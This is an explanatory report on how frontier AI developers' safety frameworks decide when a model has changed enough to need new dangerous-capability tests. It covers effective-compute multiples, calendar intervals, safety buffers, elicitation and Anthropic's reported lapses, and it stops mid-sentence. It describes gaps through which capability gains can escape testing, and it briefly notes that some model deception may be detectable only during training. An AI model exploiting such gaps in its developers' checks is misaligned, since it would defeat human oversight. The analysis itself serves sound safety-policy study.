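# How AI developers' safety frameworks define the model change that triggers new evaluations

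## What an evaluation trigger is and what it has to decide

An evaluation trigger is the rule an AI developer uses to decide when a model has changed enough, or enough time has passed, to call for new tests of dangerous capabilities. Developers set out these rules in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they test models for severe risks and act on the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI safety nonprofit METR, reports that the first such policy appeared in September 2023 and that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to adopt one. It also reports that twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Publication was voluntary at first, but California now requires it of large developers.

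A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most frameworks deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's biological tests, for example, cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work and ordering materials online.

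Some of these tests run automatically and cost little to repeat, but others need people. OpenAI runs automated "Scalable Evaluations" on every model covered by its framework. Its "Deep Dives" may involve expert attempts to extract dangerous help, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. OpenAI calls Deep Dives "resource-intensive" but does not say how much they require. A full assessment under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was similarly demanding. Staff had to map the likely routes to catastrophe, design and run tests for each, show that a realistic attacker could not get more out of the model than the testers had, and forecast how the results would change before the next round. Anthropic hoped to finish within about a month.

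If every model change required a month of expert testing, testers would never catch up. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever, because advances in reasoning could add abilities with less training than before. Models also change after launch. In a 2026 safety document for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI wrote that it was "continually iterating", so scores for an already released model may differ slightly from those it first published. Rushing the tests to keep up can make them worse. In the log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) listed avoiding "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" as a reason for spacing its tests further apart.

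Developers first run a light check of how much a model has changed, and they run the more demanding tests only if it has changed enough. Otherwise they rely on results from an earlier model, which is why the wording of the trigger matters.

### Trigger and threshold

An evaluation trigger determines when to test a model, while a capability threshold determines which results call for stronger safeguards. The trigger in Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through one. One of the policy's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model fell well short of that ability, it had to treat the model as having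 crossed the threshold and apply stricter protections against misuse and theft.

The two rules measure different things. The trigger compares one model with another, whereas the threshold compares a model with a task in the world. A large improvement on a very weak model can therefore meet any trigger and leave the new model nowhere near a threshold. The reverse case is the worrying one, in which a model sits just under a threshold and a modest improvement, too small to prompt new tests, carries it over. (The vocabulary doesn't help. Anthropic's policy described a capability threshold as "a trigger" for moving to a higher standard of protection, which is a trigger for safeguards and not for tests.)

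Developers use a margin to guard against a model crossing a threshold between tests. For a reassuring result to hold until the next full test, the model must fall short of the threshold by more than it could gain in the meantime. The more a developer lets a model change between tests, the wider this margin has to be. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may move the alert thresholds or run the tests more often. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed its responsible officer, when a model came out barely below a threshold, to permit less further training than usual until stronger protections were in place.

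*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework prescribes halting further development of such a model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The announcement concerned the results of Astra's tests, which OpenAI's testing rule required in any case because Astra was a frontier model bound for release.

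### The four parts of a trigger

Anyone who drafts a trigger has to decide what unit of change to use, which model to compare with, when to check, and what happens when the trigger is met.

A trigger can be based on an amount of computation, a period of time, a test score or a judgment in words. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, leaves the choice open and suggests time, training compute and stage of development, along with changes in who can use the model and what it can reach. Magic, a company that builds coding models, chose a score. Once a model exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test, Magic would have to bring in a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations. Google relies on a judgment about whether a model shows "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance". A numerical threshold leaves staff little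 room to argue that a model doesn't need testing, but it measures a proxy for danger and can miss a change that matters. Wording like Google's can cover any kind of change, but how it is applied depends on the judgment of people who may also be under pressure to release the model.

The choice of comparison model is easy to overlook, but it can determine whether a new test ever happens. Suppose a developer must retest after a threefold improvement, and each release is a 1.5-fold improvement on the one before. If each model is compared with the previous release, every score is 1.5, and improvements can accumulate indefinitely without a test. The scores become 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 if the comparison is with the last fully tested model, so the third release meets the trigger. Anthropic in 2025 and Google in 2026 both closed this gap by measuring from the last model, or saved state of a model, that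 had undergone the full assessment.

A developer can check a model during training, before its own staff start using it, or before public release. A check before release is the easiest to organise but comes late for some risks. METR points out that just having a dangerous model is hazardous if thieves could steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It adds that developers may be able to detect and correct some problems, such as a model that deceives them about its aims, only during training. Google makes its comparison on checkpoints, which are saved states of the model, at the end of a round of post-training, the later phase in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of data. Any full assessment of a new frontier model then comes before its first release outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted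 testers.

A trigger may lead to tests, a document, or both. Under Google's framework, it leads to a further round of tests, the "critical capability assessment", if Google also believes that the gain in capability could materially undermine its earlier reasons for judging the risk acceptable. Anthropic's 2025 trigger led to tests and then to an internal report, on which the chief executive and the responsible officer based their decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly. This kind of trigger determines when outsiders learn about a model's risks, but not necessarily when anyone tests the model.

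### Effective compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the most natural unit for a numerical trigger because developers know how much they use and more of it has generally produced more capable models. But the raw count is an incomplete measure of capability, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured efficiency gains at a fixed level of performance. They counted the operations that image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, on a standard test. The best of the later designs needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. These gains multiply with increases in the amount of computation. Between 2012 and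 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while Hernandez and Brown estimated that what they called effective training compute grew 7.5-million-fold. Better methods account for the 25-fold difference.

Effective compute, then, is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency:

effective compute multiple = physical compute multiple × efficiency multiple

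Suppose a developer trains a new model with twice the compute of its predecessor, using methods 2.5 times as efficient. The new model has 2 × 2.5 = 5 times the effective compute, meaning that the developer would have needed five times the original compute to reach the same performance with the old methods. A trigger that counted only physical operations would register a doubling. If the developer had instead kept physical compute constant and used methods five times as efficient, that trigger would have registered no change, even though effective compute would have grown just as much.

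*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute required for a language model to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that pace, a developer that bought no more chips would still have four times its current effective compute after sixteen months.

Developers can't measure the efficiency multiple directly, so in practice they infer it from performance. Anthropic's 2025 definition made this explicit by equating a K-fold increase in effective compute with the improvement on relevant tasks that would come from training the older model with K times the compute. To apply it, researchers can plot how the performance of models built with the old methods rises with compute, extend the curve, and find the point where it reaches the new model's score. The result depends on the tasks they choose (Anthropic planned a weighted mix that included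 coding and science). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that it also depends on the scale of the models and the older method used as the baseline. The measure also reduces every kind of advance to a single dimension. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, accepts that simplification and notes that major AI companies use effective compute in their strategic planning.

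Gains in compute and efficiency multiply, both with each other and from one period to the next. In an example from Anthropic's 2026 policy, each improves threefold in a year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two years of such progress in one year would be a factor of 81 (9 × 9). Anthropic uses this figure to explain a capability threshold, the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress, so the same unit can be used for both triggers and thresholds.

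### Elicitation

Effective compute describes what goes into training, but what a model can do in use also depends on elicitation, the methods used to bring out a trained model's capabilities. Some of these methods alter the model slightly. For example, developers may fine-tune it on extra examples so that it follows instructions better or stops refusing certain requests. Other methods leave the model unchanged. A user can prompt it to reason step by step before answering, give it a web browser or a way to run code, or place it inside a scaffold, a program that feeds the model's output back to it and lets it work through a long task.

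The simplest technique is to let the model try a problem several times and use a program to recognise a working solution. If a model solves a certain kind of programming problem one time in ten, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The model has learned nothing new, and its training compute has not changed. The extra computation happens when the model is used, and developers now use a great deal of computation at that stage. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 presents performance as a curve that varies with the model's reasoning effort, rather than as a single score.

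Fine-tuning usually takes little training compute compared with the original run, though this is less clear-cut now that developers put more compute into post-training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures sped up around the time that companies began using more compute when running models and more reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Those changes came within months of each other, so the timing alone cannot show how much each contributed.

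Weak elicitation gives testers a falsely reassuring result. If a model refuses a dangerous question, the testers don't learn whether it knows the answer, and a later user may find a prompt that gets past the refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore provide for tests on versions of a model that rarely refuse. Even so, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, a position it repeated in 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

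A model can become more capable than its test results showed without any retraining, because people have found better ways to use it. A trigger that counts only training compute, physical or effective, will not be set off by this change. In 2025, Anthropic used calendar time to measure accumulated improvements in elicitation, explaining that it did not yet have a metric that could estimate their effect more precisely.

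## 2023 to mid-2024: triggers set by compute and by the calendar

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first safety frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024. Of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments, only these three had already released detailed policies, according to METR. All three tied new tests to increases in effective compute, but each chose a different multiple. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a three-month interval.

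### What the developers wrote

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, committed the company to testing its models during training and fine-tuning "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training", and "every 3 months to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements". Either trigger alone required a test, so a model was due for testing after three months even if its effective compute had not grown.

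Testers had to look for signs of the next AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic loosely modelled these levels on the US government's biosafety levels, and placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. When a model met the trigger for testing, Anthropic could begin with something as simple as a multiple-choice quiz and go further only if the model did well.

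OpenAI took a different approach three months later. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to running evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. This included "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". The doubling was therefore a minimum, and OpenAI's staff would have to judge what else was non-trivial. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi quoted a narrower commitment from OpenAI's website, to run tests at every doubling "during training runs".

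Effective compute already counts better algorithms, so the separate mention of algorithmic breakthroughs seems to matter only for an advance that the measure missed. One of OpenAI's example scenarios begins with such an advance, a much more effective way of prompting, which leads the company to forecast a "critical" cyber risk within six months. But OpenAI didn't define a major breakthrough or connect the term to that scenario.

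OpenAI set no calendar trigger either. Its Preparedness team had to send a monthly report to an internal advisory group, the company's leadership and the board, any of which could change the schedule. The same scenario mentions "regular monthly evaluations", so OpenAI may have expected to test every month, but it did not commit to doing so.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) followed on 17 May 2024, with the longest compute interval and the weakest commitment. The company was "aiming to" evaluate its models "every 6x in effective compute" and "for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress". It hoped to have the framework, including these intervals, working by early 2025. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) called the framework exploratory and said the risks were beyond the reach of existing models.

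### The safety buffer

All three developers wanted to test often enough that no model would become dangerous between two tests. This also requires a safety margin (see the previous section). Google DeepMind built one into its "early warning evaluations", which were meant to flag any model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

Of the three, only Anthropic quantified this margin, which it called a safety buffer. It designed its tests to give a warning at a lower level of capability than the one it was worried about, and aimed for a gap equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute.

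To see how the buffer works, suppose that a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. A sixfold buffer puts the alarm at 100 units. In the worst case, testers examine the model at 99 units and find nothing. The next compute-based test comes due after a fourfold increase, at 396 units. The alarm goes off this time, and the model is still about a third short of the dangerous level. Training could continue to roughly 1.5 times the compute at that test before the model crossed the line:

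room left after the alarm = buffer ÷ testing interval = 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

Anthropic wanted this margin because serious tests take time, and it intended to keep training while they ran. The time this margin allowed depends on the training run. If a developer trains a model from scratch on a fixed amount of hardware, compute accumulates at a steady rate, so adding another 50% takes half as long as the run has lasted so far. The developer would have a month to finish a test that came due two months into a run, but only a week if it came due after two weeks.

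By the same formula, Google DeepMind would have needed a ninefold buffer to match Anthropic's margin, because with tests at every sixfold increase, a sixfold buffer leaves no room. Google DeepMind promised an "adequate safety buffer" but gave no figure in the main text. The critical forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* took it to mean at least sixfold. OpenAI set no buffer, but because it planned to test at every doubling, a threefold one would have matched Anthropic's margin.

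If the tests raised an alarm, Anthropic would have to pause training unless it already had the security measures for the next level in place. If it then investigated and found that the tests were too cautious, meaning that the real buffer was larger than sixfold, it could write new ones and resume training after formally updating its policy. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights, and its executives would consider deleting them. It would also revise the policy, perhaps by testing more often. For higher safety levels, Anthropic was already considering tests at every doubling.

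The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on Anthropic being able to convert a compute multiple into a test score. Its provisional test of autonomy had five tasks, each of which would take a human expert about two to eight hours. One was to build a simple worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the warning threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, which meant three of the five. Anthropic called 50% a conservative choice that implemented the buffer, but it gave no evidence that a model scoring 50% would need a sixfold increase in compute to become dangerous.

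Anthropic also used a 50% success rate on these tasks to define the autonomy part of ASL-3. Taken literally, this sets the alarm and the dangerous level at the same score, leaving no buffer. A more charitable reading is that the tasks themselves provided the buffer, since Anthropic described them as simpler precursors to real-world replication. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence.

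### The 1% allowance for elicitation

The buffer was meant to cover growth in effective compute between tests. Anthropic accounted for later improvements to an existing model separately, in its definition of ASL-3. A model counted as ASL-3 if it was already dangerous in one of the specified ways, or if it would become so with post-training techniques costing less than 1% of its total training cost. Those techniques included fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use and prompt engineering.

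For a model that cost $100 million to train, testers would have to assess what someone could make it do by spending another $1 million, or 1% of the training cost. Anthropic was partly concerned that thieves could fine-tune a stolen model as they liked. It expected that 1% would almost certainly be enough to undo a model's safety training, so a model could not stay below ASL-3 just because it refused dangerous requests.

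For the autonomy tasks, Anthropic gave testers a budget separate from the allowance and smaller than it, about $1,000 of computation per attempt, which is roughly the cost of a human expert for eight hours. Ten attempts at each of five tasks would cost up to $50,000, not counting any fine-tuning beforehand. The testers had to use these results to estimate what a model could do with the full allowance, which is one reason a single success in ten counted as a pass. Anthropic reasoned that someone could probably improve such a model until it succeeded much more often.

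Spending on this scale would barely count toward a trigger based on physical compute. If cost is proportional to compute, a fourfold increase would take 300 rounds of fine-tuning, each costing 1% of the original run.

The three-month rule was meant to catch such gains. Anthropic based the 1% allowance on the best techniques it knew of at the time, so a few months later, better techniques could draw more capability from the same model for the same amount. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) acknowledged that fine-tuning can add a lot of capability but recommended counting only the main training run, partly because remeasuring compute after every round of fine-tuning would be impractical.

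### What METR recommended

Anthropic credited METR (then called ARC Evals) with originating the idea of a responsible scaling policy and thanked it for advice on testing. The group published its own proposal, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week after Anthropic's policy. It asked developers for procedures that would catch early warning signs promptly, but it did not set a testing interval and listed how often to test among the many details still to work out.

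ARC Evals also did not treat Anthropic's fourfold interval as settled. Beth Barnes, a researcher there, listed criticisms of scaling policies that would be especially welcome, including that fourfold intervals were too large and "we could blow past the intended capability limits". Barnes did not endorse this criticism, and basically agreed with another commenter that Anthropic's threshold would very probably force a pause before an irreversible catastrophe. Barnes said this depended on details of the method that ARC Evals had helped draft, such as the one-in-ten pass mark, the $1,000 budget, and good scaffolding and fine-tuning on similar tasks.

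METR (2024) addressed the interval more directly in March 2024, in an example protocol for testing whether models could cause harm autonomously. It proposed that each model's test result should determine how much further the developer could go before testing again, rather than fixing one interval for every model. Testers would measure a model's ability, raise the score to account for planned scaling and the months of elicitation that might follow, and compare the adjusted score with a safety limit.

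The score was a length of time. METR sorted tasks into seven levels according to how long they take a human, with each level covering tasks about four times as long as the one before. Testers would average the model's success rate within each level, add up the seven averages to get a number L, and convert it into hours:

H = 4^L ÷ 60

A model that completed every task of up to about an hour and nothing longer would have L = 3 and a score of 64 minutes. METR judged that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk (more than a 0.1% chance of catastrophic harm), even after a further fourfold increase in scale. It presented this threshold as a very conservative starting point because it did not yet have a mapping from scores to safeguards that it felt able to defend.

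METR's fourfold figure matches Anthropic's interval, but METR's applied only to models with low scores. A more capable model might need another test sooner, or might not be safe to scale up at all. Anthropic's interval stayed at fourfold whether the last test had found nothing or had come close to a worrying result.

METR also aimed for evaluations that took less than a month and cost less than $2 million, so ten a year would cost up to $20 million. It thought that much more than this could become a significant expense for the smallest frontier developers. A developer that tested at every doubling without interrupting training might have to run several evaluations at once, which METR hoped was "not completely impractical".

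In companion guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) asked evaluators to declare that their safety margin was large enough to cover gains from further elicitation, scale and time. Ideally, someone would later check the declaration by comparing the model's actual performance with the forecast. Anthropic's first policy had no such check on its sixfold buffer.

### A 64-fold increase in nine months

Suppose that a developer has tested a model and, nine months later, has one with 64 times the effective compute. OpenAI's rule gives six test points (at 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 times the original level) because 2⁶ = 64. Anthropic's gives three (at 4, 16 and 64 times) because 4³ = 64. Google DeepMind's gives two, at 6 and 36 times, since the next would come at 216. (Strictly, OpenAI's threshold was more than a doubling, which would put the sixth point just beyond the end, but OpenAI also promised to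 test after training.)

When these tests would take place depends on how the developer reaches 64 times the old model's effective compute. It might release a series of models, with effective compute growing by the same percentage every month. Or it might train a single large model from scratch on a fixed amount of hardware, and that model would pass the old one's level after a sixty-fourth of the run. In the table, a compute test and a calendar test that fall on the same date count as one.

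| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute interval | 2x | 4x | 6x |
| Compute tests | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Timing in months, steady growth | 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6, 7.5, 9 | 3, 6, 9 | 3.9, 7.8 |
| Timing in months, single run | 0.3, 0.6, 1.1, 2.3, 4.5, 9 | 0.6, 2.3, 9 | 0.8, 5.1 |
| Calendar tests, in months | none | 3, 6, 9 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Total tests, steady growth | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Total tests, single run | 6 | 5 | 5 |

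If compute alone triggered tests, OpenAI would test three times as often as Google DeepMind. Calendar tests remove most of that difference. If compute grows steadily, Anthropic's compute tests fall on the same dates as its calendar tests, so Anthropic runs fewer tests than Google DeepMind despite setting a stricter compute multiple.

These totals assume that a calendar test doesn't restart the compute count. If it does, Google DeepMind's total under steady growth drops from five to three, because effective compute would grow only fourfold between calendar tests, short of the sixfold trigger. Google DeepMind didn't specify which method it would use.

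The single run also shows a drawback of measuring progress in multiples. OpenAI's first three tests would come in about the first five weeks, when the new model had at most an eighth of its final compute. Its last two would be four and a half months apart, as the model approached its full capability. Under Anthropic's compute rule alone, the last gap would be almost seven months, but the calendar tests at three and six months would fall within it.

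The early tests also create a problem for the safety buffer. Anthropic's first compute test would fall about 17 days into the run, at four times the original compute level. If the old model had barely stayed below the warning threshold, the buffer would run out at six times the original level, about eight days later. A month-long evaluation would not finish until the new model had reached eleven times that level. Anthropic would have to test faster or pause the run, even though its buffer was larger than its testing interval.

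A 64-fold increase in nine months is much faster than the trend at the time. According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, training compute was growing about fourfold a year. If algorithmic progress also halved the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, as estimated in the previous section, effective compute was growing about elevenfold a year. At that pace, a doubling takes around three and a half months, a fourfold increase seven months and a sixfold increase nine. Anthropic and Google DeepMind would therefore have reached their three-month dates before their compute triggers. The compute triggers would matter mainly when a developer made a large jump, as developers often do when they start training a new generation of models.

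### What the frameworks left undefined

OpenAI used the term "effective compute" without defining it. Anthropic defined it as roughly the compute that a model would have required without improvements in training techniques. It planned to estimate this by tracking how capabilities grew with scale, using measures such as cross-entropy loss, which reflects how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. But it didn't specify which text or which older techniques to use as the baseline. Two teams that made different choices could get increases of 3.5x and 4.5x for the same model, and only the second result would require a test.

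In a footnote, Google DeepMind described effective compute as a performance measure that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. The company estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute would correspond to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large, but cautioned that there was no direct relationship between effective compute and model size. The upper figure fits a common rule of thumb that developers enlarge a model and its training data by the same factor. Compute then grows with the square of model size, and the square root of six is about 2.45.

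The term was easy to misread. In *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, written for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2024) described the rule as a sixfold increase in the computing power used for training, which leaves out better algorithms. Albergotti also described the three-month rule as applying to a model fine-tuned for three months. "Fine-tuning progress" could mean that, or three months of advances in fine-tuning methods, whether or not anyone had applied them to the model.

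None of the three developers named anyone to measure effective compute, and none provided for an outsider to check the figure. Anthropic appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer to report to the board each quarter on how well the company was following its policy. OpenAI planned independent audits of its evaluations, but these would cover the results of completed tests, not decisions that a model had changed too little to need testing. Google DeepMind was still exploring how to involve independent parties.

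The starting points were unclear too. OpenAI did not state which earlier model a doubling was measured from. Anthropic did not state whether its three months ran from the start or the end of the previous tests, and later called its definition of the interval ambiguous. Its rule applied "during model training and fine-tuning", so it was also unclear whether the three-month interval still applied to a model that the company had released and was no longer training. If a released model turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, Anthropic planned to stop offering it to new customers and look for serious risks in its existing uses, but it set no deadline for checking whether this had happened.

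The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, described the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks in *Scaling AI Safely* as worth encouraging but underspecified and not conservative enough. The paper argued that such frameworks could not become meaningfully binding until developers had better ways of evaluating risk.

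## 2024: what the first year under fixed triggers showed

In 2024, Anthropic applied its fourfold rule to four new models. It ran the full set of tests on one, Claude 3 Opus, and found that the other three had not changed enough to require them. In October, it reviewed its own compliance and reported four lapses.

Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published in May, clarified some points that the policy's original wording had left open. A model was due for testing once it reached four times the compute of the most recently tested model, whether or not that earlier model had been released. Staff also retested the company's most capable model every three months, even if it had finished training.

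### Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, from March 2024, described the company's first full run of its evaluation process. The card gave test results but didn't state how much effective compute had grown since the previous model. Testers used a version of Opus that rarely refused requests and ran several rounds of tests, starting with versions from earlier in training.

Opus failed at least three of the five autonomy tasks, so it fell short of the three passes that would have set off the warning. It passed a simplified version of one task, building a fake copy of Anthropic's own service that steals customers' access keys. Testers sometimes used easier versions, or made fewer than the planned ten attempts, because a model that failed the easy version would not manage the full one.

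In biology, Anthropic set two warning signs. One was a gain of more than 25% in accuracy when non-experts answered questions relevant to bioweapons using the model rather than Google alone. The other was a 25% gain over Claude 2.1, an earlier model, on either of two question sets. Opus met neither, though people using it without safeguards were slightly more accurate and faster. It scored lower than Claude 2.1 on some experimental tests of biological design, which Anthropic took as a sign that its testers had failed to bring out everything Opus could do. Any trigger that compares two models has this weakness, because if testers don't bring out the newer model's full abilities, the change looks smaller than it is.

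To meet the cyber threshold, a model had to succeed at least once in five attempts in two of six categories, and security experts then had to find its work convincing. Opus scored 30% on one task, but the experts were not concerned because it had needed substantial hints. Anthropic concluded that all the Claude 3 models belonged at ASL-2, the lower of the two safety levels it had defined in detail, but conceded that the results did not comprehensively rule out risk.

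### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the fourfold line

Three months later, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was faster, cheaper and better than Opus. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* acknowledged the improvement but reported that the model "does not trigger the 4x effective compute threshold" for the full protocol. Anthropic did not publish the multiple it had measured.

The largest gain was in autonomous programming. In an internal test, models were given a description of a bug or missing feature in an open-source project and had to change the code so that it passed hidden tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Opus. Anthropic used similar tasks to check for dangerous autonomy, so this was a large gain in one of the areas the trigger was meant to cover.

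Scores on a test of this kind can climb steeply over a modest range of effective compute, so a gain of 26 percentage points may be consistent with less than a fourfold increase. The gain therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic measured wrongly. But if the measurement was right, a fourfold interval was wide enough for a large gain in autonomous coding to occur without requiring a full round of tests.

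Anthropic tested the model even though its policy did not require it. The company said it wanted practice and had separately promised governments to test before any major release. It ran evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and autonomy, using threat models and tests that it had improved since Opus. If any result had crossed a preset threshold, a council of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the evaluation leads and outside experts would have decided whether to test more intensively or add protections. The UK's AI Safety Institute tested a near-final version before release, and METR did an initial exploration of the model's autonomy. Anthropic did not say what the full protocol would have added.

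Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* of October 2024 covered two more models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neither met the trigger, but Anthropic again ran safety tests. The US and UK institutes jointly tested the upgraded Sonnet before release. The table gives Anthropic's published scores for all four models. SWE-bench Verified is a public test of fixing real software problems, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition for high-school students.

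| | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced (2024) | March | June | October | October |
| Full protocol required | yes | no | no | no |
| Internal coding test | 38% | 64% | 74% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 22.2% | 33.4% | 40.6% | 49.0% |
| GPQA | 50.4% | 59.4% | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| AIME, one attempt | 7.9% | 9.6% | 5.3% | 16.0% |
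| AIME, most common of 64 answers | 12.1% | 16.7% | 10.1% | 27.6% |

The best score on each coding test had more than doubled in seven months. Anthropic did not name the model it used for comparison in its October decision. It may no longer have been Opus, because the three-month rule had required further testing in between.

### The lapses Anthropic reported

When Anthropic replaced its first policy in October 2024, it published a review of how well it had followed the old one. Anthropic had finished its most recent round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. Staff had replaced the autonomy tasks listed in the policy with others they considered a better test, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal update first. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques. In one unnamed domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer.

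Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. It said the three extra days had gone into better elicitation, and it resolved the conflict by extending the interval to six months. According to the new policy's change log, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods. If a round takes about a month, as Anthropic hoped, testers on a three-month schedule spend a third of the year running evaluations.

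The delay was the easiest lapse to detect but the least serious. The missing elicitation was more worrying. Anthropic said some tests had left out techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering, and best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. Neither technique was unusual, and Anthropic's public benchmark tables from June 2024 used chain-of-thought prompting for most of the reasoning and mathematics tests. A dangerous-capability test without it may underestimate what an ordinary customer could get from the same model.

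Anthropic believed that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Its results for Opus support a narrower claim, that the model was far enough below the autonomy threshold that it probably wouldn't have reached it even with better prompting. This reassurance would weaken as models improved.

The missing buffer undermined the compute trigger, because testing at every fourfold increase in compute was safe only if the tests gave at least that much warning of danger. In one domain, Anthropic had no measurement showing that they did and had relied instead on empirical observations and rough predictions. It considered this acceptable while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

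Critics were more troubled by the new policy than by the lapses. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that employees would now design evaluations as they went along and send the evidence to a chief executive with a huge incentive to release, and that "practically nothing is predefined". The last claim overstates the change to the triggers, since the new policy kept both the fourfold threshold and a time limit, but it is more accurate about the rest of the protocol. Anthropic had dropped the prespecified tests, the sixfold buffer and the 1% allowance for elicitation, arguing that such specifics go out of date and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer.

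### Why effective compute is hard to measure

Anthropic's choice of tasks could change the effective compute it inferred for a model. Claude 3.5 Haiku solved nearly twice as many problems as Opus on the internal coding test but did worse on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, so its inferred effective compute was higher than that of Opus based on coding and lower based on science. Anthropic later planned to use a weighted mix of tasks, and the choice of weights could decide whether a model needed testing.

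Developers can also calculate effective compute in more than one way. Suppose a developer wants a model that costs less to run, so it trains one a third the size of its predecessor on nine times as much text. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of text, so it triples. According to scaling laws, the smaller model will perform about as well as the old one. Effective compute has tripled if the developer multiplies physical compute by a fixed efficiency factor for its methods, but it hasn't changed if the developer infers it from the model's performance.

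Suppose the developer fully tests this small model because a calendar test is due, then trains a large one with nine times the original compute, using the most efficient balance of model size and training text. Under the first method, this is another tripling and falls below a fourfold trigger, but under the second it is a ninefold increase, so the model needs testing.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy defined the metric by performance, which suggests the second method. But it described the details as an open research question and allowed for replacing the metric. Later work, including *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, has not resolved the difficulty.

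Another problem is that the measure leaves out improvements made after pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training. The original policy included fine-tuning improvements in its definition of effective compute. In the 2024 version, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, and later gains from fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding counted only toward the calendar limit.

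Those gains were probably large. In a footnote about a different threshold, Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024, frontier AI's training compute grew 4.2-fold a year and its algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold. It informally estimated that improvements after training were worth another threefold. Multiplied together, the three figures come to about 35-fold a year.

A measure that captures only the first two factors grows about twelvefold a year, so it takes nearly seven months to reach fourfold. Over the same period, improvements after training would add a factor of about 1.85:

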